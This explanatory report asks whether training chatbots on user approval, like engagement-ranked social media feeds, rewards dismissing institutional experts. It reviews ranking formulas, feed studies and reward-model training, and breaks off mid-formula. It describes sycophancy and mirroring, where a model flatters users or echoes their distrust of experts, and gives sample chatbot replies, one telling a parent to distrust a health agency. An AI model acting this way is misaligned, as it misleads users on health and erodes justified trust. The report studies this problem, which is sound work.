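# Does training chatbots on user approval reward dismissing institutional experts, as social media feeds do?

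## What is being compared, and what would count as a yes?

Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X produce their feeds with recommender systems, software that chooses and orders existing posts or videos for each user, usually by predicting what the user will react to. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes a new answer to whatever the user types. Critics of social media have long argued that feeds reward people who tell their audiences not to trust scientists, health agencies, courts or established newsrooms, because such posts draw reactions and reactions determine what the feed shows next. Chatbot companies also collect users' reactions and use some of them in training. If the same incentive carried over, chatbots would drift towards telling people that experts deserve less trust, without anyone intending it.

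Much of the research on how user feedback affects chatbots measures agreement with the user. This evidence is easy to misread because a chatbot can agree with a user without criticizing experts.

### How a feed ranks posts

X (2026) has published the core code of its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient case. The software collects candidate posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model then estimates, from the user's past behaviour, how likely that user is to take each of fifteen actions on each post: like it, reply, repost, click, linger, follow the author, block the author, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

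score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The posts with the highest scores appear first, apart from a few adjustments, such as one that stops a single author from filling the feed.

Suppose a like counts for 1, a reply for 5 and a block for −20. A health agency's vaccine reminder has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.065. A post calling the agency corrupt has a 3% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.03 + 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.16. The second post ranks higher even though fewer people like it. This sum has no term for whether a post is true, though some platforms do add such terms. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes final scores that combine predicted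 reactions with other signals, including the credibility of the source.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, almost every platform ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement, which it treats as a proxy for larger goals such as advertising revenue and users who come back. Platforms do this because they can't trace those goals to the choice of one post at one moment, but they can immediately record what a user did with each post. The choice of proxy matters, as YouTube found when ranking by clicks brought a flood of misleading thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to expected viewing time.

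### How developers train a chatbot

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), a study of openly documented models, describes at least three stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including what people have written for and against health agencies. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, developers adjust it towards answers that people or automated judges prefer. Often they first train a reward model, a second model that learns from preference data to score answers, and then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Other methods train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some developers add further stages, such as practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

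OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last part of this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with several reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be one of them. Unlike a feed's score, which selects from what people have already written, the reward changes what the model will write later.

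### Engagement and approval

An engagement signal records what a user does, such as a click, reply, share, viewing time, session length or return visit, whether or not the user liked what they saw. Companies tune their feeds to raise figures that include session length and return visits per day, according to a second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. An approval signal is a user's judgement of an answer, given as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a vote for one of two answers.

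What people engage with can differ widely from what they value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people reply to posts that make them angry and watch videos they wish they could stop watching. It treats an explicit like as better evidence than a click that someone values a post. Researchers often describe this as a difference between revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) and stated preferences (what they say they want when asked). *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares the two in young adults, measuring revealed preferences by how often they engage with different kinds of news source and stated preferences by how they divide a supply of coins among those sources.

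Social media and chatbot companies both collect engagement and approval signals, so the comparison doesn't divide neatly into engagement for feeds and approval for chatbots. X counts likes and "not interested" clicks. When OpenAI tries out a new model on a small group of users, it looks at usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Approval is also a weaker guide to what people want than it first appears. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) distinguishes between behaviour, preferences and values, and notes that preferences may be impulsive or reflective. A parent who gives a thumbs-up to a soothing answer about vaccines has stated a preference, but within seconds and usually without knowing whether the answer was right.

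### Four answers to one question

Institutional expertise means claims backed by bodies with recognised procedures for checking them, such as health agencies, universities, courts, statistical offices and established newsrooms. In *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies*, DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025) contrast these bodies, which earn belief through credentials and peer review, with online influencers, who earn it through warmth and apparent sincerity. Devaluing expertise means telling people to trust experts less because of who those experts are. Disputing a particular finding with evidence does not count.

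A parent might tell a chatbot that the national health agency recommends several vaccines on a standard schedule, add that spacing them out seems safer, and ask what to do. About half of US parents share this mistaken belief, according to an October poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. Here are four possible replies. The follow-up studies in the disputing reply are imaginary.

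| Answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Defending | "Keep to the schedule. Spacing the doses out leaves your child unprotected for longer, and there is no good evidence that it is safer." |
| Disputing | "Keep to the schedule, but one of the agency's claims looks out of date. It puts protection from this dose at ten years, and two larger follow-up studies found that it fades after about six. Ask about a booster." |
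| Agreeing | "That makes sense. You know your child best, and spacing the doses out is a careful choice." |
| Distrusting | "I wouldn't go by what the agency tells you. The people there look after the drug companies and their own careers." |

Only the distrusting answer devalues expertise. The disputing answer contradicts the agency without attacking its credibility, and gives the parent something to check. The agreeing answer is bad advice and might harm the child as much as the distrusting one would, but it contains nothing about whether to believe the agency.

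The agreeing answer displays sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts or the situation call for something else. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim needed correction, qualification or resistance. If the parent had said that vaccines often cause a sore arm, agreeing would have been correct.

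Sycophancy and devaluing expertise can occur together, as when a parent who already despises the agency gets the distrusting answer. Each can also occur without the other. If the parent trusts the agency, the same answer devalues expertise but isn't sycophantic. A chatbot that agrees with a parent who insists the agency is never wrong is being sycophantic, but in a way that raises the standing of experts.

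Disputing a claim needs to be distinguished carefully from distrusting its source, because an attack on a person can be as persuasive as an attack on the data. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 students a series of science claims, each from a named researcher and some followed by a criticism. Learning of a flaw in the study, such as a missing control group, lowered support for the claim by an average of 0.63 points on a six-point scale. Learning that the researcher had a financial conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59, though the students had heard nothing against the data. Remarks that the researcher was sloppy or had a degree from a poor university had no clear effect. The claims were deliberately unfamiliar, so the figures may not carry over to vaccines, on which many people have firm views. Still, anyone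 searching chatbot answers for contempt should look for allegations about motives at least as hard as for insults to competence. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, measure trust as belief in scientists' competence, benevolence, integrity and openness, which can serve as a checklist. An answer devalues the agency if it says the agency generally lacks any one of these qualities.

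Barnes and colleagues note that a specific allegation can be fair. If a vaccine study's author took money from the manufacturer, that bears on the study, and a chatbot that mentions it is doing something close to disputing a finding. The distrusting answer goes further, since it would apply to anything the agency recommended. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* lists cherry-picking and other misuse of evidence separately from attempts to discredit the scientist, and a chatbot could misuse evidence without trying to discredit anyone.

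Experts are sometimes wrong, so an answer that defers to them less is not in itself a failure. DiResta and Kleinfeld, who want institutions to regain influence, list the 2007–2008 financial crisis and parts of COVID-19 policy among "very real failures by experts and political leaders". Official advice can also change for contested reasons. In February KFF (2026) reported that the US government had cut the number of childhood vaccines it recommends for routine use, and KFF's October poll followed a presidential order to split the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three separate shots. *One Year In* (2026), a spring poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 68% of US adults thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations. A chatbot that reports such a dispute, and compares the reasons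 different medical bodies give, is not devaluing expertise. The agency in the example is unnamed because an answer defending a real agency might fit the evidence one year and not the next. A chatbot that deferred too much would keep repeating an official error after the evidence had contradicted it.

### Four links that can fail separately

For approval training to reproduce what critics see in feeds, four things have to be true:

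1. Users reward content that devalues experts.
2. The signal that the company collects records that reward.
3. Optimisation acts on the signal.
4. The output shifts against experts in general, and not only for users who already distrust them.

A yes needs all four. Any one of them could hold for feeds and fail for chatbots, or the reverse.

The example suggests a way to test whether users reward dismissing experts. Researchers could randomly give sceptical parents either the agreeing answer or the distrusting one, matched for length and tone. Both answers side with the parent, but only the distrusting one attacks the agency. If it gets higher ratings, parents are rewarding the attack itself. If the ratings are equal, parents are rewarding the agreement, and the link fails even among the people most likely to reward an attack. The test should also include parents who trust the agency, because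 they rate answers too and may rate the distrusting one lower.

Even if users enjoy such answers, their approval may never reach the company's data in usable form. Vaccine questions could be too rare, or the people who rate answers could be unlike the people who ask the questions. Evidence for the second link would be a higher rate of thumbs-up or winning votes for devaluing answers in the data that companies actually train on. How much ratings favor agreement clearly depends on who gives them and under what instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred answers with rejected ones in three sets of preference data. In one, where crowdworkers played the part of users, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, with annotators from five countries, there was almost no preference, with figures of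 15.8% and 14.3%.

Feeds can reward posts that users did not mean to reward. An angry reply defending an agency raises the score of the post that attacked it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tested whether engagement matches what users want by asking Twitter (now X) users about the posts in their feeds, and found that they did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected.

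Testing the optimisation link requires comparing two copies of one model, trained alike except that one also learns from user approval. The link holds if that copy devalues experts more than the other does. It fails if the copies match, which could happen because the approval signal is too faint or because rewards for accuracy outweigh it. A finished chatbot that gives the distrusting answer is weak evidence about approval training, because the habit may have come from pre-training text or from the example answers. Yang and colleagues found that, across three families of open models and three benchmarks, the models already showed at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training began.

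If the copy trained on approval gives more distrusting answers, researchers still need to check which users receive them. The model may be mirroring, which means answering the same question differently to match the views each user appears to hold. Mirroring can look like a general shift if researchers test only with sceptics, so they need to ask the parent's question in three ways, from someone who voices distrust of the agency, from someone who voices trust, and with no hint either way. If distrusting answers rise from 2% to 12% for the sceptic and stay at 2% for the other two, the model has learned to mirror. That may well harden the sceptic's views, but it gives nobody else a reason to think less of the agency. A rise in the version with no hint would be a shift against experts in general if it also appeared when the question concerned a court ruling or an official unemployment figure.

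## Do social media feeds reward content that dismisses institutional experts, and is the cause the algorithm or the audience?

Researchers who compare ranked and unranked feeds, mostly on X (formerly Twitter), have found that ranking brings more anger, more hostility between political camps and fewer posts from news organisations. None of the studies described here counted posts that tell people to distrust scientists, doctors or health agencies, so the claim that feeds reward contempt for experts rests on indirect measures, some much more closely related to it than others. It is also unclear whether the algorithm or the audience is the cause, because people react slightly more to unreliable news than to reliable news even on a platform that shows the newest posts first.

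### What an angry reply is worth

A feed scores each post with a weighted sum of predicted reactions, so the weights affect which posts rank highest. Twitter published its weights in 2023. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with for 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists two of the penalties, −74 for negative feedback such as "not interested" and −369 for a report.

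One reply was therefore worth 27 likes, and a furious correction counted just as much as a thank-you note.

Under these weights, the health agency's reminder from the imaginary vaccine example, with a 4% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, scores 0.02 + 0.0675 = 0.0875. The post calling the agency corrupt, with a 3% chance of each, scores 0.015 + 0.405 = 0.42. If one reader in a thousand would press "not interested", the second post loses 0.074 and still scores higher. If five in a thousand would, it loses 0.37 and drops below the reminder. So whether this feed rewarded the attack would depend on how many offended readers replied, which raised the post's score, and how many pressed "not interested", which lowered it.

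X has since replaced that system but kept the basic formula. Researchers can't tell from the formula alone which posts will rank highly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the formula's predictions come from models that Twitter trained on its users' behaviour and couldn't release without violating their privacy. Platforms also change their weights often. Researchers therefore have to collect real feeds to find out what they favour.

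Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for signs that people reply to things they dislike. They collected feeds from 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, scored posts for the values each expressed (tradition, caring, obedience to rules and so on), and compared these with the values users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and −1 exact opposites. Likes and reposts tended to go to posts that fitted the user's own values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies didn't follow that pattern, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. The posts the feed promoted tended to conflict with users' values, with a correlation of −0.15.

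Epstein and colleagues suspect that argumentative replies train the system to show people more of what they object to. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement they recorded (about 65 of 961 reactions), and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The most promoted values were obedience to rules, security and tradition, which don't look much like a rejection of authority.

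### What the studies counted

A study designed for this question would have coders read posts and mark those that attack experts' honesty, competence or motives. The studies available here mostly counted links to websites with poor credibility ratings, hostility towards political opponents, or attacks on elites in general, which are easier to count. Four imaginary posts show how different each of these can be from devaluing expertise.

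| Imaginary post | Devalues expertise? | Low-rated link? | Hostile to political opponents? | Anti-elite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes, without a link, that the health agency lies to protect drug companies | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| A link to a celebrity rumour on a website that fact-checkers rate poorly | No | Yes | No | No |
| "The other party hates this country" | No | No | Yes | No |
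| "Politicians and bosses get rich while ordinary people pay" | No | No | No | Yes |

The doctor's post is the hardest to classify because an anti-vaccine account whose owner claims medical credentials is attacking an institution while relying on the authority of the profession behind it. A study that looks only at links will miss the post, and a study of partisan hostility will count it only if readers see the agency as belonging to the other party, as they do in some countries and some years.

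### What ranking adds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, separates the effect of ranking from people's own choice of accounts. In February 2023, the team recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, it collected the first ten tweets the ranked timeline would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

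The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (based on how much the chronological tweets varied), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. In the ranked timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18).

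Milli's team also tried re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The re-sorted timelines had less anger and partisanship, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If a reader counts the health agency among the opponents, a feed built on what that reader asks for might contain as many attacks on it as before. Thumbs-up ratings for chatbots are also stated preferences, so the same worry applies to them.

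The study used a tiny pool of posts, about half of them already picked by engagement ranking, so civil posts from the other political side may have been scarce. The participants were younger than Twitter's users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The hostility it examined was between political camps, so the study supports a claim about anger and partisanship much better than one about experts.

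*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how feeds treat institutions, because it sorts posts by the kind of account that wrote them. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in the chronological feed and in the ranked feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked feeds, a drop of 58.1% after adjusting for differences between users. Posts by political activists appeared 27.4% more often in the ranked feeds.

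That large loss for newsrooms doesn't necessarily mean that attacking them was rewarded. News outlets post all day, so they probably fill a chronological feed whether or not anyone reacts, and many other ways of sorting would cut their share. Entertainment accounts gained 9.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for activists. Conservative outlets lost about the same proportion of their presence as liberal ones. Accounts that the researchers classed as official, presumably including government agencies, held steady at around 5%. If ranking on X had reduced the presence of institutions in general, official accounts should have lost share too.

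*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) had participants browse X for a week with the type of timeline fixed. The algorithmic timeline carried less news, as in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues captured, but the news was of higher quality. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a drop in the visibility of news on Facebook to changes in the company's own software. A company can therefore make newsrooms' posts less visible even if its users haven't rewarded anyone for attacking newsrooms.

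For the X study, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They measured users' opinions, including one that bears on trust in legal institutions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (contrary to the rule of law, for instance), against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. This is weak evidence of a general loss of trust, because someone can reject one investigation and still trust courts, and answers to the question obviously track party loyalty. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects are specific to one platform at one time and may depend on what its owner wants.

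In *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*, Corsi (2024) used about 2.7 million tweets from two weeks in January 2023 on COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which scientists and health agencies are the main authorities. Corsi compared the views of tweets linking to websites with low and high credibility ratings, matching the tweets by number of reactions and the author's number of followers. Tweets with low-credibility links got 19.2% more views than those with high-credibility links on COVID-19, and 95.8% more on climate change.

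Nearly all of this difference came from tweets that had the most reactions and were posted by accounts with the most followers. This weakens the evidence that the algorithm was responsible, because accounts in that group are matched least closely by size. Corsi sorted accounts into four bands by follower count, and the top band includes both accounts that barely qualify and the largest on the platform. If the low-credibility accounts in that band had more followers than the others, they would have drawn more views without any help from ranking.

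The credibility score also applies to the website, not the post. Among those top tweets, the most-viewed low-credibility one linked to a *Daily Mail* article alleging that an army unit had spied on critics of lockdown. That allegation is hostile to the government, but it concerns specific conduct, could be true or false, and isn't a call to stop believing epidemiologists.

Corsi also found that low-credibility links had a much bigger advantage among accounts with the old blue tick, which Twitter gave to prominent people and institutions before it began selling ticks. The advantage was bigger by 155 percentage points for COVID-19 and 138 for climate change. This is what one would expect if credentialed contrarians do well, but Corsi didn't record how many of the accounts belonged to doctors or scientists. The comparison group of verified accounts with reliable links also probably includes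 newsrooms that post their own articles dozens of times a day, and few people see most of those posts.

### The same tilt where nothing ranks the posts

If ranking caused people's extra engagement with unreliable news, the effect should disappear on a platform that doesn't rank posts. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, collected nearly 11 million posts linking to news sites, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They used quality ratings for 11,520 websites, which combined several sets of scores by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, so that a large following or a talent for catchy writing couldn't explain the result.

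A user's links to the lowest-rated sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-rated ones. The gap ran in the same direction on all seven platforms, including those where most users lean left, and was particularly large on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that the underlying reason may be users' own tastes, perhaps for content that is new, negative or moralising.

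This is good evidence that the audience matters, but weaker evidence that it rewards contempt. The seven per cent gap is small, and it seems to come more from a weak response to large, reputable outlets such as *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Reuters than from enthusiasm for the worst sites. Readers may scroll past a Reuters story because they have already seen the news that morning, not because they are hostile to Reuters. Reliable news also still gets many more reactions in total, because people post far more links to it.

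Fact-checkers, journalists and academics supplied the ratings, so a low score partly reflects the views of established institutions. A website that specialises in attacking those institutions might score badly for that reason alone. Mosleh and colleagues reasonably answer that politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate news sites much as professionals do.

Mosleh's data from X included views as well as reactions. Low-rated links got more views too, but their advantage in views was only a fifth as large as their advantage in reactions. Either X was limiting the reach of such links, or the people who reacted to them had few followers to pass them on to. In both cases, the audience's preference for these links was stronger than their advantage in reach. This is hard to reconcile with Corsi, who found that low-credibility links got extra views even among tweets with similar numbers of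 reactions. Mosleh's comparison is better controlled because it compares each user's posts with that same user's other posts. But it covers all news, not only science, and comes from a year later, after Twitter had changed its system, so the two results could both be right for their own periods.

The 7% figure comes from comparing users with themselves, so it barely reflects accounts devoted to attacking the health agency, which never post the Reuters link that would serve as a comparison. If the reward goes to people who build their whole reputation on distrust, this method will hardly detect it.

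Ranking also influences Mastodon indirectly. Its users share articles whose headlines were often written for ranked platforms, and many users picked up their posting habits on other platforms. The study leaves out Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok because they don't allow outsiders to collect this kind of data, and omitting such popular platforms may matter more.

### Did ranking create the demand?

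The philosopher Dan Williams thinks the audience is more responsible than the algorithm. In a 2025 essay in Public Seminar, he argues that newspapers and broadcasters used to keep out many widely held opinions, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes out of prejudice. Social media removed these gatekeepers, so views that educated elites reject, including right-wing populism and conspiracy theories, could reach an audience that already existed. He cites research suggesting that belief in conspiracy theories is no more widespread than it used to be, as one would expect if platforms mainly made existing beliefs visible. He grants that ranking content by engagement makes what becomes popular worse.

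Williams offers open publishing as a cause. Comparing ranked and unranked feeds can't detect its effect, because Mastodon allows it as much as X does. If open publishing accounts for most of the contempt for experts online, switching off the ranking would change little, which fits Mosleh's results well.

Audience demand explains Milli's results less well. The users in that study had already chosen whom to follow, yet the ranked feed showed them more anger than a chronological feed of those accounts, and they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Williams, who writes of "revealed preferences", could reply that behaviour is a better guide to demand than survey answers. The dispute then depends largely on what counts as demand. If a paediatrician spends the evening rebutting a false post about vaccines, it would be odd to conclude that the paediatrician wants more false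 posts, yet a ranking system that weights replies heavily treats the rebuttals as a reason to show more of them.

The essay is also mainly about populism and the gap between voters and elites on subjects such as immigration and crime. Distrust of scientists often accompanies populism, but someone can want a tougher immigration policy and still take the vaccine that the health agency recommends.

### How the audience and the weights combine

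Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, offer a mathematical model in which neither side does the damage alone. People want to learn some unknown fact, for instance the net benefit of a vaccine, and choose among news items that each carry an imperfect signal about it. The platform ranks the items by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like, a share or another endorsement, and η (eta) is a weight the platform chooses. The model assumes that users prefer to click on items that lean toward their own views and click more on items that appear higher up. It also assumes that they highlight only items close to their existing beliefs, and that people with extreme beliefs highlight more readily.

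Suppose an accurate article gets 100 clicks and 5 shares, while an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 30 shares. If η, the weight the platform gives shares relative to clicks, is 0, the accurate article leads by 100 to 60. With η at 1 it still leads, by 105 to 90. With η at 2 it trails by 110 to 120, and the gap then tends to widen because the higher position brings more clicks. The audience initially behaves the same way in all three cases, and the platform changes only how much it counts shares, a reaction in which extreme users are over-represented. Germano and colleagues show that raising η increases engagement, polarisation and misinformation, so a company that cares only about engagement will tend to set η higher than is good for everyone else.

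"Extreme" here means far from the truth in either direction. A post claiming that a vaccine is perfectly safe for everyone would gain in the same way as one calling it poison. The model explains how ranking could crowd out careful statements of the evidence, but not why attacks on experts should do better than exaggerated faith in them, unless we also assume that the eager sharers are mostly distrustful of experts. That may be true only on some topics.

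Facebook's decision in early 2018 to give more weight to shares and reactions provided a rough test of the algorithm's effect. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues found that after the change, people who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to hold extreme positions and more hostile to the other side, relative to people who didn't. Other things may have changed for internet users in the same period, and the study again measured political attitudes rather than attitudes toward experts.

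The model, in which a platform gains engagement by showing people worse information, also predicts that a platform would lose engagement if it cut back on inflammatory posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found no clear sign of such a loss in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. For ten days they raised or lowered the number of posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility in the feeds of 1,256 people on X. The rates at which people liked and reposted things didn't change significantly. However, ten days is short, and likes and reposts may be the wrong measure, since hostile posts seem best at provoking replies.

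### Posts that attack elites

Research on populist politicians comes closer to measuring contempt for institutions, because it counts attacks on elites as a class. For *Populism Fuels Love and Anger* (2020), Jost, Maurer and Hassler had 42 trained students classify all 1,540 Facebook posts that Germany's main parties and their leading candidates published in the month before the 2017 election. A post counted as anti-elite if it portrayed groups such as "the established parties", "the economic leaders" or "the media" as corrupt or indifferent to the people. About one in seven posts did so, compared with about one in three posts by the right-wing populist AfD.

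These anti-elite posts received 66% more Angry reactions on Facebook than other posts, after adjusting for the profile, the number of followers and the topic. They also received 12% more likes, with a margin of error from 0% to 26%. The increase in likes may matter more, despite being less certain, because likes are far more common. An average post in the sample got 2,726 likes and 87 Angry reactions, so 12% more likes would be over 300 extra clicks, while 66% more Angry reactions would be fewer than 60. A platform that counted every reaction equally would give anti-elite posts a modest advantage, or possibly none, but the advantage would be larger if the platform gave Angry reactions extra weight.

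Some angry users may have been angry at the elites in the post, and others at the politician who posted it. This makes little difference to how a system that counts reactions ranks the post, but anger at the politician would not be evidence that audiences like attacks on elites. Posts favourable to ordinary citizens also did well, getting 29% more likes and 59% more Love reactions. Their increase in likes was larger than the increase for posts attacking elites.

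Jost and colleagues review earlier studies and report mixed findings. Bobba (2018) found that Italian politicians' posts got more likes when they excluded outsiders, but not when they were anti-elite. Heiss and Matthes (2019) found that anti-elite posts in Germany and Austria drew more Angry reactions. Blassnig and colleagues (2019) found that populist content had no effect on the likes, shares or comments individual posts received, but that politicians who often used it got more interaction overall.

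Anti-elitism is a better measure of contempt for experts than news quality or partisanship, since it at least concerns whether to believe people in authority. It is still a rough measure, because among the elites that the German student coders looked for, only the media overlap with institutions whose job is to check claims. A voter may enjoy seeing party leaders called corrupt and still trust doctors and the statistical office. Anti-elitism was also difficult to code. Any two students agreed about 80% of the time, but their agreement fell below the usual threshold for reliability after correcting for chance.

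### What creators learn

Feeds also affect what people write next, and this may matter more than their effect on existing posts. Jost and colleagues point out that politicians can read the reaction counts under their posts, see which messages work and adjust. Anyone else with an account can do the same. Someone who posts about vaccine schedules one day and about the agency's corruption the next can see which post got more reactions.

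Milli's team note that their own audit could understate the influence of ranking. If people have learned to write the angry posts that ranking favours, those posts fill the chronological timeline as well, so comparing the two timelines on a single day misses that part of the effect. Long-running experiments on a few thousand users also miss it, because they change what the participants see while everyone else goes on writing for the ranked feed.

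A 7% advantage for links to worse sources would be too small for creators to notice from their own numbers. In the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, the middle half of posts had between 174 and 8,197 likes. Much of that spread must come from differences in account size, but even a single author's posts vary by far more than 7%. When replies carry a heavy weight in the ranking, any creator could notice the benefit of a post that sets off hundreds of furious replies.

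But the mix of content can change even if creators learn nothing, because those whose manner happens to attract followers grow, while others give up or stay small. Blassnig and colleagues found that frequent populists did better on all their posts. That would fit this explanation, but it might also mean that populist parties have keener supporters or are better at organising them. Jost and colleagues mention signs that the AfD urged its followers to react.

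The experiment on X shows how a few weeks of prominence in a ranked feed can give activists an audience that lasts after the prominence ends. People whom Gauthier and colleagues moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not news outlets. The researchers then calculated what these people would see if they returned to the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts by conservative activists would be 28% higher, in relative terms, than for people who had never switched. Moving other people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on the accounts they followed, which may partly explain why it didn't change their opinions either.

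Williams also describes a learning process, but in his account creators and politicians discovered that populist ideas were more popular than they had realised, and supplied them. If Williams is right, a doctor with a few thousand followers gains by attacking the health agency only where many people already distrust it. If replies drive the ranking, the doctor can gain even where most readers trust the agency, because they will reply to object. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow accounts with medical credentials over several years, separate posts that attack the agency's honesty from those that dispute its findings, and check whether the attacks become more frequent after they draw approval or after they draw objections.

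## How do user ratings and session length get into a chatbot's training?

People who post on a feed can see how many reactions they get and change what they post next. A chatbot's behavior changes mainly when its developer retrains it or replaces it with a new version, so users' reactions have an effect only if the developer acts on them. Developers have described four ways of acting on reactions, including the A/B test, which can shape a product without any reaction entering its training.

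| Route | What the company records | What it does with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single answers | A thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart | Trains a reward model to predict the rating, then trains the chatbot towards answers that score well |
| Votes | Which of two answers someone picks | Trains a reward model on the pairs, then trains the chatbot towards answers that score well |
| Behaviour | Whether the user writes again, asks for a different answer or comes back another day | Trains a model to predict the behaviour, and favours answers that score well |
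| A/B tests | Ratings and return visits for several versions, each given to a random group of users | Releases the version with the best figures |

### Votes between two answers

A vote shows which answer someone preferred, but training needs a score for each answer. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

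P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the conversation so far, A and B are two possible replies, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A. P is the probability that a voter picks A over B, and e is a constant, about 2.718. P is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and 88% if A scores 2 points higher.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each vote adds a penalty of −log P(winner beats loser). The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave the winning answer a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave that answer a 27% chance, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The formula has no term for the voter's reason, so a vote for an accurate answer has the same effect as a vote for a flattering one.

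The result also depends on how much x reveals about the voter. Suppose that one voter in five distrusts the health agency and picks the distrusting answer over the defending one 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it 10% of the time. The distrusting answer then gets 24% of all votes, and the formula puts its score about 1.15 points below the defending answer's. A chatbot trained on that score would defend the agency to everyone, even sceptics. But if the sceptics' messages make their distrust obvious, the reward model can learn a separate pattern for them, in which the distrusting answer leads by about 1.39 points. The chatbot would then learn from the same votes to mirror each user's view of the agency.

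The people who compare a chatbot's responses for training need not be its users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained a reward model for helpfulness on pairs of responses that expert annotators had compared, using a Bradley-Terry loss. OpenAI examines users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons as part of its A/B tests, but does not say whether those votes also train a reward model.

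### Adding approval to other rewards

A thumbs-up concerns one answer, so a developer can train a reward model to predict it without any pairs. Developers usually combine that prediction with their other rewards. The simplest combination is a weighted sum, as in a feed's score:

total = main + w × approval

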